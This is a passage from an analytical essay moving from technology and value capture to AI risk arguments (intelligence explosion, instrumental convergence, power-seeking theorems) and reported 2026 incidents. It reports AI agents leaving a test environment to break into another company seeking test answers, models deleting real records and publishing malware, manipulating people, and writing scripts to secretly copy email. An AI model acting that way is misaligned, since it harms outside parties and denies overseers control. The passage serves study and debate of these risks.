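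In a 1984 article, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the history of the bicycle to challenge the idea that designs succeed because they are efficient. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle partly because it was dangerous, while many women and older men wanted one they would not fall off. Makers first offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists, who didn't mind vibration, laughed at it until riders began to win races on it. The groups judged bicycles by different standards, and the modern bicycle won only when enough of them saw it as a solution to their own problem.

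Their history is a good answer to Ellul's comparison with 3 and 4. It is a weaker objection to Winner's claim, because it explains how a design comes to be adopted, not what happens to people's aims afterwards. Winner objected in 1993 that this kind of research follows the groups that influence a design and tends to miss those that never had any influence.

Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher who had studied under Marcuse, took a position between the two sides. He agreed that designs build in some people's values at the expense of others', but argued that the public can change the designs. One of his examples is Minitel, a network of home terminals that the French telephone authority introduced in the 1980s to distribute information. Users began using it to send each other messages, and the network changed to accommodate them. They succeeded because the network could carry messages, whereas a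 pupil who dislikes a multiple-choice test has no comparable way to change how the computer scores it.

### What can be tested

Researchers can test whether people's conduct and stated aims change after they adopt a particular technology, and whether similar people without it change less. Winner suggested a larger test, working out how much of the US federal budget or of consumer spending fits the ordinary model of tools and how much fits reverse adaptation, but said it was not his purpose to carry it out. The test would be difficult because a senator who votes for a new fighter plane can usually cite both a foreign threat and a local factory.

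No such test could settle Ellul's claim about technique as a whole, as long as he can redescribe every exception as another kind of efficiency. Heidegger's claim about how people see the world is at least as hard to test. Evidence alone also cannot show that a change in people's aims is a change for the worse. A woman who comes to love long bicycle rides through the country has adapted her ends to the available means, and she seems no worse off.

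### Value capture

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen treats whether the change happens as an empirical question and argues separately that it is harmful. Value capture happens when someone with rich or still unformed values meets a simplified version of them in her surroundings and lets that version dominate her reasoning without adapting it. Nguyen describes how two friends of a relative wore step-counting Fitbits on a long holiday in Europe. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily target.

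Value capture takes more than using a number. A man who wants to feel better may aim for a certain number of steps, ask himself after a few months whether it is helping, and give it up if it isn't. He still judges the target by his richer idea of health. In less obvious cases of value capture, people would go on describing their values in the same words, so a survey would not detect the change. An academic, for example, may sincerely say that she cares about truth and yet judge every article she writes by how often others cite it.

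Nguyen's main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the law school rankings published by U.S. News & World Report. Before the rankings, some schools specialised in research, some in corporate law, and some in serving poor communities, and applicants had to think about which kind they wanted. Afterwards, schools that kept an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, so most gave it up. Nguyen grants that administrators may have been responding to incentives, but he uses the applicants as his example of capture because most of them seemed to care about the rank itself. However, Espeland and Sauder drew on online discussions among applicants, and people who discuss law schools online may be unusually interested in rankings.

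The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, partly avoids the problem of incentives. The committee that produced it warned at length that it was a gross simplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, governments mostly ignored the warning and became very eager to rise in the ranking, although no concrete reward depended on it. Prestige is also a reward, however, so incentives may still explain some of their eagerness.

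In the published paper on value capture, Nguyen argues that people do better with values they have adjusted to their own lives. When he took up rock climbing, he first tried to manage harder and harder climbs, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He began to enjoy it when he aimed to climb gracefully instead. Someone who adopts a standard measure without adjusting it loses the benefit of that kind of experience. An earlier version of the paper also argued that value capture violates autonomy. Nguyen dropped that argument after reading feminist work on relational autonomy, because people get many of their values from others and often buy Fitbits precisely for the motivation. He remains undecided about it.

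Nguyen argues that a better measure would help only up to a point, because large institutions need numbers that mean the same thing everywhere. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. The unit reflected what people needed from land, but only someone who knew the place could say how big a hide was there. An acre is the same size everywhere, which makes it easy to administer from far away but much less informative about whether the land can support a family.

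### A school that rises in the rankings

A school has 25 hours of lessons a week. It spends h of them preparing pupils for a test and the rest on writing and discussion. Suppose, for illustration, that

average test score = 50 + 2h

quality of writing = 30 + 3(25 − h),

where a careful reader would mark the writing out of 100, but nobody does. With 10 hours of test preparation, the school scores 70 on the test and 75 for writing. A newspaper then begins to rank schools by their test scores, and the head teacher doubles the preparation to 20 hours. The test score rises to 90, the school climbs the table, and the quality of writing falls to 45. If the two matter equally, the average has dropped from 72.5 to 67.5.

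Each extra hour of preparation adds two points to the test score and takes three from writing, so the school gets worse overall only if writing should count for more than 40% of the total. Someone who thinks it should count for less should welcome the change. But if all the schools start with the same scores and make the same change, none rises in the table and each loses 30 points in writing.

So far the head teacher may only be responding to incentives, and may regret every lost essay. It becomes value capture if she comes to think that a school with 90 is simply better than a school with 70. One way to tell would be to abolish the ranking and see whether she brings the writing lessons back, as we would expect if she had only been responding to pressure. If she doesn't, her values may have changed, but timetables and habits could also be the reason.

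### What metrics reveal

The same numbers can also do a great deal of good. Suppose that a third of the pupils come from poor families and average 50 on the test, while the others average 80. The overall average is 70. Before the test, the head may have sincerely believed that her school served all its pupils well, and her teachers' impressions may have been biased without their noticing. Separate scores for the two groups make the neglect visible and give parents grounds for complaint that the school cannot dismiss as opinion. Local knowledge also has dangers. An official who decides how much land makes up a hide can favour his cousin, which is harder to do when land is measured in acres.

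Nguyen does not deny this. He says value capture is a trade-off and not always wrong, and he does not object to using metrics as information. But it may be hard to get the benefit without the risk, because a bad score puts pressure on a school only if people care about the score. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recommend using several metrics at once, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people most affected. The school could publish the gap between the two groups, pay outsiders to read a sample of essays, and ask pupils what they are learning. When these sources conflict, someone will still have to decide how much each one matters, which requires judgement in Weizenbaum's sense.

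Thomas and Uminsky think the problem is fundamental for AI because most current approaches centre on optimising a metric. *Culture in the Code* (2026) goes further and describes AI optimisation as Nguyen's value capture "operating at machine speed and civilizational scale". The comparison is imperfect, since software that maximises test scores never contained a richer idea of education for the scores to replace. But this makes the problem worse in one respect, because software that has only the step count to go on cannot detect that the count was the wrong target, whereas a person may notice that her Fitbit is making her miserable and take it off. People have to notice the software's mistake, which they are less likely to do if they have adopted the same measure themselves.

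*Culture in the Code* also argues that specifying values more precisely won't help, because a precise specification leaves less room for the original value once it becomes the target. That seems too strong as a general rule. If the newspaper had found a reliable way to mark writing, the school in the example would have had a reason to keep teaching it. The argument is more convincing for values whose meaning people need to keep working out, such as what makes an education good, because a fixed target can discourage them from doing so.

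## From 1965: machines that pursue goals of their own

Wiener worried that people might notice a machine's mistaken purpose too late to correct it. Later writers added that a capable machine might try to prevent the correction, which would be the most serious form of override.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument starts from a reason to expect machines far more capable than people. In 1965 I. J. Good, the statistician who had said that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, imagined a machine that could far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could "design even better machines", and those could design better ones still. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes Good's conclusion that there would "unquestionably"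 be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, but he gave no argument about whether it would be.

"Unquestionably" is too strong. If every generation of machines adds half as much capability as the one before, the gains come to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which never exceeds 2. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink this fast, and we can't infer the size of the gains just from knowing that a clever machine can design a cleverer one.

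Luuk's own objection is that a machine would have to learn much of what it needs by experiment, and intelligence does not make a physical experiment run faster. In his model, an agent chooses which hypothesis to test next. With probability β it picks a productive one. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r, the share of hypotheses that are productive. Its chance of success on each test is therefore

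β + (1 − β) × r.

If one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and an agent with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the first progresses about 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage cannot exceed ninefold (0.9/0.1), however rare productive hypotheses become. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose perfectly still needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, compared with 9.4 when they were quick, as in software.

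The ceiling depends on the values chosen for β, though. The same formula allows a thousandfold advantage over an agent that chooses almost at random. The model also fixes the resources each test requires, whereas a better scientist may think of a test that requires fewer or answers several questions at once. Luuk concedes that the bottleneck is much weaker in purely digital work. Finding a flaw in a computer network requires no laboratory, and AI agents have so far caused the most alarm in computer networks.

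### Almost any goal, and much the same means

None of this explains why a very capable machine would oppose anybody. In 2008 the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, whatever they were built to do, unless someone explicitly counteracted these tendencies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted the idea but disliked the word "drive". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pointed out that hardly anyone has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet most people do it because not doing it would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

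Bostrom's case rests on two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. A machine could be very good at all of these and use them only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

Bostrom argues that a very intelligent being might not see that counting sand is pointless, though many people feel that it would. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at arranging for all his agonies to come on Tuesdays. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that would move anyone who fully understood them, a machine might plan superbly without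 being able to fully understand them. This seems right, but the thesis only concerns which machines are possible, not which ones people are likely to build.

In his *instrumental convergence thesis*, Bostrom expected many intelligent agents with very different final goals to pursue some of the same things, because those things help with almost any goal. He listed five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology, and acquiring resources. For example, a machine that calculates the digits of pi will calculate no more digits if people switch it off, and probably fewer if they give it a new goal. With more computers, it could calculate more. It therefore has some reason to resist the people and take the computers, although it places no value on its own life and has no hostility towards people.

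Giving a machine a modest goal might not limit the resources it uses. Bostrom imagined a machine whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using resources to check and recheck the count, as long as doing so doesn't interfere with its goal.

Bostrom qualified these claims more than his readers often remember. Software that can copy itself need not care about any particular copy. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. Extra intelligence has drawbacks, and he gave the example of the sea squirt, which digests part of its brain once it has found a rock to settle on. Seizing resources may not be worth the trouble for an agent with equally powerful competitors. His boldest claims were about a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom also hedged in his 2014 book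 *Superintelligence*, writing only that we can begin to see "the outlines of an argument" for fearing existential catastrophe as the default outcome.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in the essay "Value is Fragile" (2009) that getting a machine's goals nearly right might be worthless. He imagined a future shaped by minds that had all our values except a sense of boredom. They might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever. He compared this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which does not connect you to someone nearly the same as the person you wanted to call.

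Many errors in values are not like a wrong digit. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The system is misaligned, but nobody needs to worry about it. Yudkowsky claimed only that more than one omission could be fatal, not that every omission would be. His argument also requires a machine that pursues its goals to the limit and whose goals nobody can revise. If people could still revise them, they would presumably add a missing value such as boredom after seeing the first few repetitions. So the fragility of value is mainly a reason to worry about machines that resist correction, and it gives no independent reason to expect that machines will resist it.

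### One outcome against three

A small example shows how resistance to shutdown could arise from almost any goal, without assuming that the machine dislikes being switched off. Suppose a machine must choose between two moves. One shuts it down permanently. The other takes it to a hall with three doors, where it must pick one and stay behind it forever. We don't know the machine's goal, so we draw a reward for each of the four final outcomes, independently and from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four can be reached only through the hall, so the probability that the machine's best outcome requires the second move is 3/4. With 99 doors, it would be 99/100.

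Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, one that does not need independent draws. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward in each one. Any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The 10 falls on shutdown in 6 of them and behind a door in the other 18. So even if a machine prefers shutdown, most reshufflings of its rewards give a machine that does not. They proved, roughly, that if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, at least as many reshufflings favour the action with more options as favour the one with fewer.

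Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which they measured as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect if it starts in state s, and R(s) is the part it gets for starting there. E averages over the goals the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can collect only that state's reward. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of the two rewards.

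The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. If the usual scoring is replaced with almost any assignment of rewards to the game's configurations, an agent that maximises its average reward will tend to avoid the ghosts, because being eaten leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other configurations within reach.

The theorem covers only agents that behave optimally in finite environments. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that trained systems rarely behave optimally, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward rather than pick one blindly. They only conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. A later paper by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), removed the need for optimal behaviour and extended the result to a wide range of decision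 procedures. But this result also rests on counting the ways someone could redirect an agent toward different outcomes, and leaves open which of these ways training would select. Neither result covers a machine that is unsure what people want and might therefore accept shutdown, a possibility that value alignment researchers explored in a model called the off-switch game.

### Whether training draws goals at random

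The obvious objection is that a machine's goals are not chosen at random. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a mugger. That does not mean he is lucky not to be one, because nothing in his upbringing made the swap at all likely. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most reshufflings of his values would favour a crime, but their number has no effect on how he behaves. Thorstad thinks the same is true of a machine whose training was imperfect but reasonably well chosen.

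He also shows that the count depends on how we divide up the outcomes. In his example, a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, where the machine can only count sheep, replaces the single shutdown state. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there and staying. Either designers can easily remove the danger by building a Dreamland, or a sensible machine would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case we learn little from the number of states. A defender of the theorem could say that the outcomes open to a running machine differ in ways that matter for real goals, whereas the states in Dreamland do not. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on knowing something about the machine's goals, and the argument was appealing because it seemed to work without such knowledge.

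Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a machine's goals are random, and finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. He models the machine's desires as a number for every way the world could turn out, with the numbers drawn independently around a common average. Given any two acts with different expected consequences, the machine is as likely to prefer the first as the second. In the example of the hall, it is as likely to prefer shutdown as the first door. With more than two options, some biases do appear, toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping one's present desires, and toward acts that allow more choices later.

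The bias toward later choices agrees with the 3/4 in the example, but Gallow denies that keeping three doors open amounts to taking power from anyone. A machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for a larger budget, since raising the money would delay the milk.

But Gallow's model assigns each world's value independently, so a machine may value one world highly and another that differs by a single atom very little. Real goals have more structure. Someone who wants paperclips, for example, wants them in both worlds. With such goals, most good plans might begin with the same step, such as getting money, even if any two particular plans are equally likely to be the better one. So Gallow's result does not show that realistic goals fail to converge. Whether they converge depends on the structure that training produces, and he and his critics would probably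 agree that nobody can discover this by reasoning alone.

Gallow and Thorstad also argue that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it, an objection that does not depend on random goals. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't trying to make that much because he prefers to spend his time on other things. Thorstad would find the contents of a bank useful, but he doesn't rob it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Bostrom's conclusion requires machines that want power so much that they would accept the permanent ruin of humanity to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare such machines to states, which seek power but do not normally obliterate all their competitors.

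Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the convergence thesis but thinks it may predict little, because we often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power until we know what it wants. He expects the thesis to predict more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. That seems plausible, because a shopkeeper who robs a bank loses his shop and his friends, whereas a dictator can often take the money and keep everything else. If he is right, the good behaviour of weak systems is poor evidence about how very strong ones will behave.

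*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* also disputes one item on Bostrom's list, the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to serve that goal, because the agent no longer has it. Gallow's result supports the opposite view, and the disagreement seems to be about whether rationality judges an agent by the goals it has before the change or after it.

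The best reply to the objection about randomness is that training could favour power-seeking directly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that gaining influence or resources often helps to produce results that trainers reward. Penalising the power-seeking that trainers see may teach a system to seek power discreetly, or only when nobody is watching. Training can also instil a goal that merely coincided with the intended one. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in a setting with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests.

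Thorstad thinks that such failures mostly happen in very simple systems, and that language models understand too much to make them. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models do not take instructions as literally as the monkey's paw did, but it is weak evidence of how they would act, because answering a hypothetical question in a chat is very different from working alone for days on a scored task.

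The psychologist Steven Pinker has a similar view of literal-minded machines. His 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* argues that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and that people expect clever machines to be domineering because evolution made clever primates that way. Bostrom could agree, since this is close to his orthogonality thesis. His machine takes the computers to calculate digits of pi and has no goal of dominating anyone.

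Pinker also argues that the stories about literal-minded machines are self-refuting. They require engineers who can build an all-powerful machine but would give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but can't work out what people meant. He considers interpreting intentions and balancing conflicting goals to be part of intelligence. But a machine could understand people's intentions without serving them, just as a con man understands his victims and is more dangerous to them as a result. Pinker's point about testing is stronger, because engineers do test what they build. He added in 2019 that no program had yet "made a move toward taking over the lab", which was true at the time.

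### What trained systems have done

Researchers have long known that trained systems can satisfy the wording of a goal and miss its point, which they call specification gaming. One example of proxy substitution comes from a 2017 simulation, in which an agent earned more reward the fewer dry tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

Later cases involved agents with access to real computers. The Hindustan Times reports that in December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an AI agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, described unauthorised behaviour that included trying to mine cryptocurrency and connect to outside machines. Mining turns computing power into money, so this looks more like the acquisition of resources that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. It could also be a pattern learned from training text, with no further purpose.

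The most serious known case began on 11 July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had access to its production systems until 13 July. According to the Hindustan Times, they were looking for the answers to their test and expected to find them at another company. OpenAI's August technical report suggests that the agents had also unexpectedly begun to communicate with one another during the tests.

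OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July, six days after the break-in had ended. Until then it had not known what its agents were doing, much as Wiener's patient could not sense the position of his own limbs. If it had known, it could presumably have stopped them on the first day.

Between July and September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents of its own. In each, a model in a cybersecurity test had access to the real internet by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which real systems installed. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping. An early version of Opus 4.6 entered another organisation's system and read a user's personal information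 after its attempts to abort had failed.

These cases differ from the attack on Hugging Face because the people running the tests had told the models to attack something and had left real systems within their reach. Deleting a real company's records is bad whoever made that possible. But if a model mistakes a real business for a fictional one, its behaviour is little evidence of whether it would knowingly override anyone. That two models backed off or tried to abort is, if anything, mildly reassuring about their aims, though the cases are less reassuring about people's ability to contain them.

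In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models from both companies had used social engineering (manipulating people) to get the results they were after. It recorded 19 actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These are counts, not rates, so they show that both models will sometimes do this but not how often.

Another British organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, counts reported incidents in which AI systems escape control. It found 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. The increase is hard to interpret because companies were using more agents by August, and people were surely more willing to report what those agents did after the Hugging Face attack.

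On 18 November OpenAI disclosed an incident from a few weeks earlier. After an agent's context, the working record of what it has been told and done, was reset, the agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran the scripts and sent no email. OpenAI said it suspected, but was not certain, that the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

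### Over-pursued tasks or loss of control

OpenAI said in August that its models' actions in July were unintended and "a byproduct" of their attempts to solve the cybersecurity tests. On this reading, agents under pressure to score well took an assigned task too far, as the tomato agent did with much less skill. In November, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the same events a "significant loss of control". He said the agents had also come back and taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. He worries something similar could happen in financial markets.

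The two readings are compatible, because "byproduct" is about why the agents did it and "loss of control" is about whether anyone could prevent it. Russell himself accepts the first explanation, saying that the agents went to steal information from another company because OpenAI had asked them to do well on an exam. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a rebellious machine either. He predicts that a machine with an ordinary goal will acquire access and resources that nobody offered it if these help, which is a fair description of what happened in July.

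So the attack on Hugging Face supports a modest version of instrumental convergence, and it counts against the idea that a system that understands language well will stay within limits any sensible person would take for granted. It does not show that such systems would ruin humanity to gain power, which is the claim Thorstad disputed. By both OpenAI's account and Russell's, the agents were trying to do well on a test. OpenAI was testing them on break-ins, which partly explains their conduct, and agents doing a company's accounts might be less inclined to break into other systems.

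The email scripts are the hardest to explain as a byproduct, since secretly copying someone's email does not obviously help with any task. But the agent did not run them, and if OpenAI's guess is right, they came from a flaw in safety training. The case suggests that trained systems can acquire odd dispositions that serve no goal, which Bostrom's theses do not predict.

Whether the July incident counts as loss of control depends partly on the definition. In September the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defined it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The "or" leaves unclear whether failing at one of the three is enough. If it is, the incident qualifies, because OpenAI did not direct or constrain its agents for at least two days, though it could apparently still stop them once it found out. The incident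 also fits the definition of override, since the agents' aim conflicted with other people's property and privacy and nobody stopped them in time. Unlike Wiener's factory owner, the people affected survived easily and could repair the damage.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, seems to describe a larger loss of control. According to the Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, the report finds that today's systems have early forms of some of the necessary abilities, but that these are still too weak for people to lose control of the systems, and that the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk are "unusually ambiguous". This is compatible with Russell's view of July if the report means a loss that people could not reverse. The Korea Times also mentions that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic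 tests, so the incidents may exaggerate what the same models would do in ordinary use, though they are still evidence of what happens when the guardrails fail.

### Whether to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. According to The Korea Times, he also outlined a plan for companies and governments to ensure that more capable models still follow the commands and values of responsible people. In 2023 he and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

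Some of Amodei's staff were more pessimistic. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned days before, he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at 10% and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and that his own estimate was above 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. These are personal estimates, and nobody knows how to check them. But if the people building a technology sincerely give such numbers, it is hard to see how they could justify proceeding at full speed, except by arguing that someone worse would do it instead.

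Also in September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway announced a declaration that asks for more than a slower pace. It calls for international standards, compulsory testing before release, and a legal bar on marketing systems that fail the safety and control tests. Such a rule would slow only the developers whose systems fail, which makes it easier to defend than a general pause. It would not by itself have prevented the July attack, which happened during testing.

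The opponents have different reasons. President Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development, though he granted that some regulation was necessary. The AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks that gradual development will keep the risks manageable. He expects people to have their own AI assistants to filter out manipulation, as spam filters do with junk mail, and breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Pinker argues from history in his essay. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because engineers and governments learned from accidents and kept improving their designs. On this view, a long pause would also interrupt that learning.

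Thorstad thinks that the international attention to existential risk requires a correspondingly strong argument, and that weaknesses in the argument make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive. This is a fair criticism of how people divide their money and attention. It is a less persuasive reason against caution, because we normally put the burden of proving that a bridge will stand on its builder.

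Pinker's history is encouraging only if the accidents are small enough to learn from. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible, says that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. He compares safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine because he thinks it would require extremely complex software to run for a century or more without a single bug. That standard is probably too demanding, since most aeroplanes land safely despite having bugs. Yampolskiy could answer that an aeroplane, unlike a superintelligence, does not modify itself while running.

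Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, examined this kind of dispute systematically. They used several language models to extract the reasoning behind guests' opinions about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. The contradictions came mostly from different forecasts and different beliefs about cause and effect, and seldom from different values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but the finding is plausible, and it implies that incidents like those of 2026 ought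 to change some minds. The events of July were evidence that people can recover from a failure, and also that capable agents had arrived before the means to contain them.

Luuk proposes restricting what agents may do and what they can find out, rather than how intelligent they are. In his simulations of digital work, a very intelligent agent progressed 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps required authorisation, because waiting for permission takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. Some institutions are already adopting or proposing similar limits. Several US banks are reportedly limiting what their own agents can access, and in June India's central bank proposed that the firms it regulates be able to override, suspend or switch off their models. Such limits appeal to opponents of a slowdown because they let development continue. However,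 they must hold against the agents they are meant to restrain, and the limits of OpenAI's test environment failed to do so in July.

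## From 2004: value alignment as the proposed remedy

Restrictions on AI agents would matter less if people could rely on the agents' aims. Wiener asked for a machine whose purpose is the one people really desire, and value alignment is the attempt to build one. In the examples described so far, from the points in the war game to the logged visits in the care home, the people who wrote down the machine's purpose left out something important. Many researchers have therefore tried to make machines find out what people want, instead of having someone write it down.

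### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not his *volition*, Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky argued that a machine with enormous power should serve people's volitions.

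Yudkowsky proposed that an advanced machine work out the volition of humanity as a whole. It would predict "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act only on the wishes that people still shared. He did not mean a majority vote, since a strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled wish of 60%.

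Yudkowsky preferred extrapolating people's wishes to giving a machine any list of moral principles. A machine that followed ten good principles would disregard everything else people care about, so it might keep them safe by taking away their liberty. A list would also preserve its writer's opinions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online article on Yudkowsky's later views, gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence and tell it to promote glorious deaths in battle. Under the 2004 proposal, by contrast, the machine would have to replace itself or shut down if it found that people, on reflection, did not want a machine to act on their extrapolated wishes.

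Yudkowsky recognised the danger that claims about what people would want are hard to check. Among humans, he wrote, if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, because people are too ready to interfere in each other's lives. He was willing to let a machine go further, but suggested that the harder a predicted wish would be to explain to people today, the less the machine should do to fulfil it. It could still prevent things that people would come to regret. For example, if our distant future selves will probably love cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand, the machine should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. Later in the essay, however, he decided that such rules might not belong in the machine's initial program, because they could make the program too hard to improve. Without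 them, people would have less protection against wishes that they do not recognise as their own.

Arbital doesn't recommend the proposal for anyone's first advanced AI. Everyone working on a project might be able to accept it as the goal for their second, after a simpler machine with a limited task has removed the immediate danger. If people's extrapolated wishes conflict about pizza toppings, the machine should leave pizza toppings alone. If they conflict about everything, including whether people should stay alive, the designers have probably defined "extrapolated" badly and should think again. That is sensible, but it leaves the designers to judge which answers count as mistakes. The article also warns that a team that needed a dozen attempts would probably stop at the first one whose flaws it could not see.

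A note that Yudkowsky added in 2023 describes how a fair-looking version could go wrong. Suppose people settle their disagreements by bargaining, and if they fail to agree, the machine picks one person at random to decide everything. Suppose also that 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and that the hell they would create is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For everyone else, a failure to agree is then worth

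0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

which is worse than nothing. They would do better to hand over every resource in exchange for a promise not to create the hell. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing the problem. He adds that anyone who cannot reliably spot such things, possibly including himself, is not clever enough to carry out the proposal.

### Machines that learn from what people do

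Other researchers wanted a machine that could learn from people as they are. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) quoted Wiener's warning and concluded that designers should build machines that converge on the right purpose over time, instead of putting a specific purpose into them.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches someone's behaviour and infers what rewards she is pursuing. The machine's goal has to be to get her what she wants, since a robot that watches a woman make coffee every morning should not end up wanting coffee itself. Watching is also a poor way to learn, because someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where she keeps the spare beans, or what to do if the pot is still on the hot plate.

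Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore described a game in which two players, a human and a robot, receive the same reward. The reward depends on a number, θ, that only the human knows. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ and revises them as it watches the human. Since both players gain when the robot learns, the human has a reason to teach and the robot a reason to ask.

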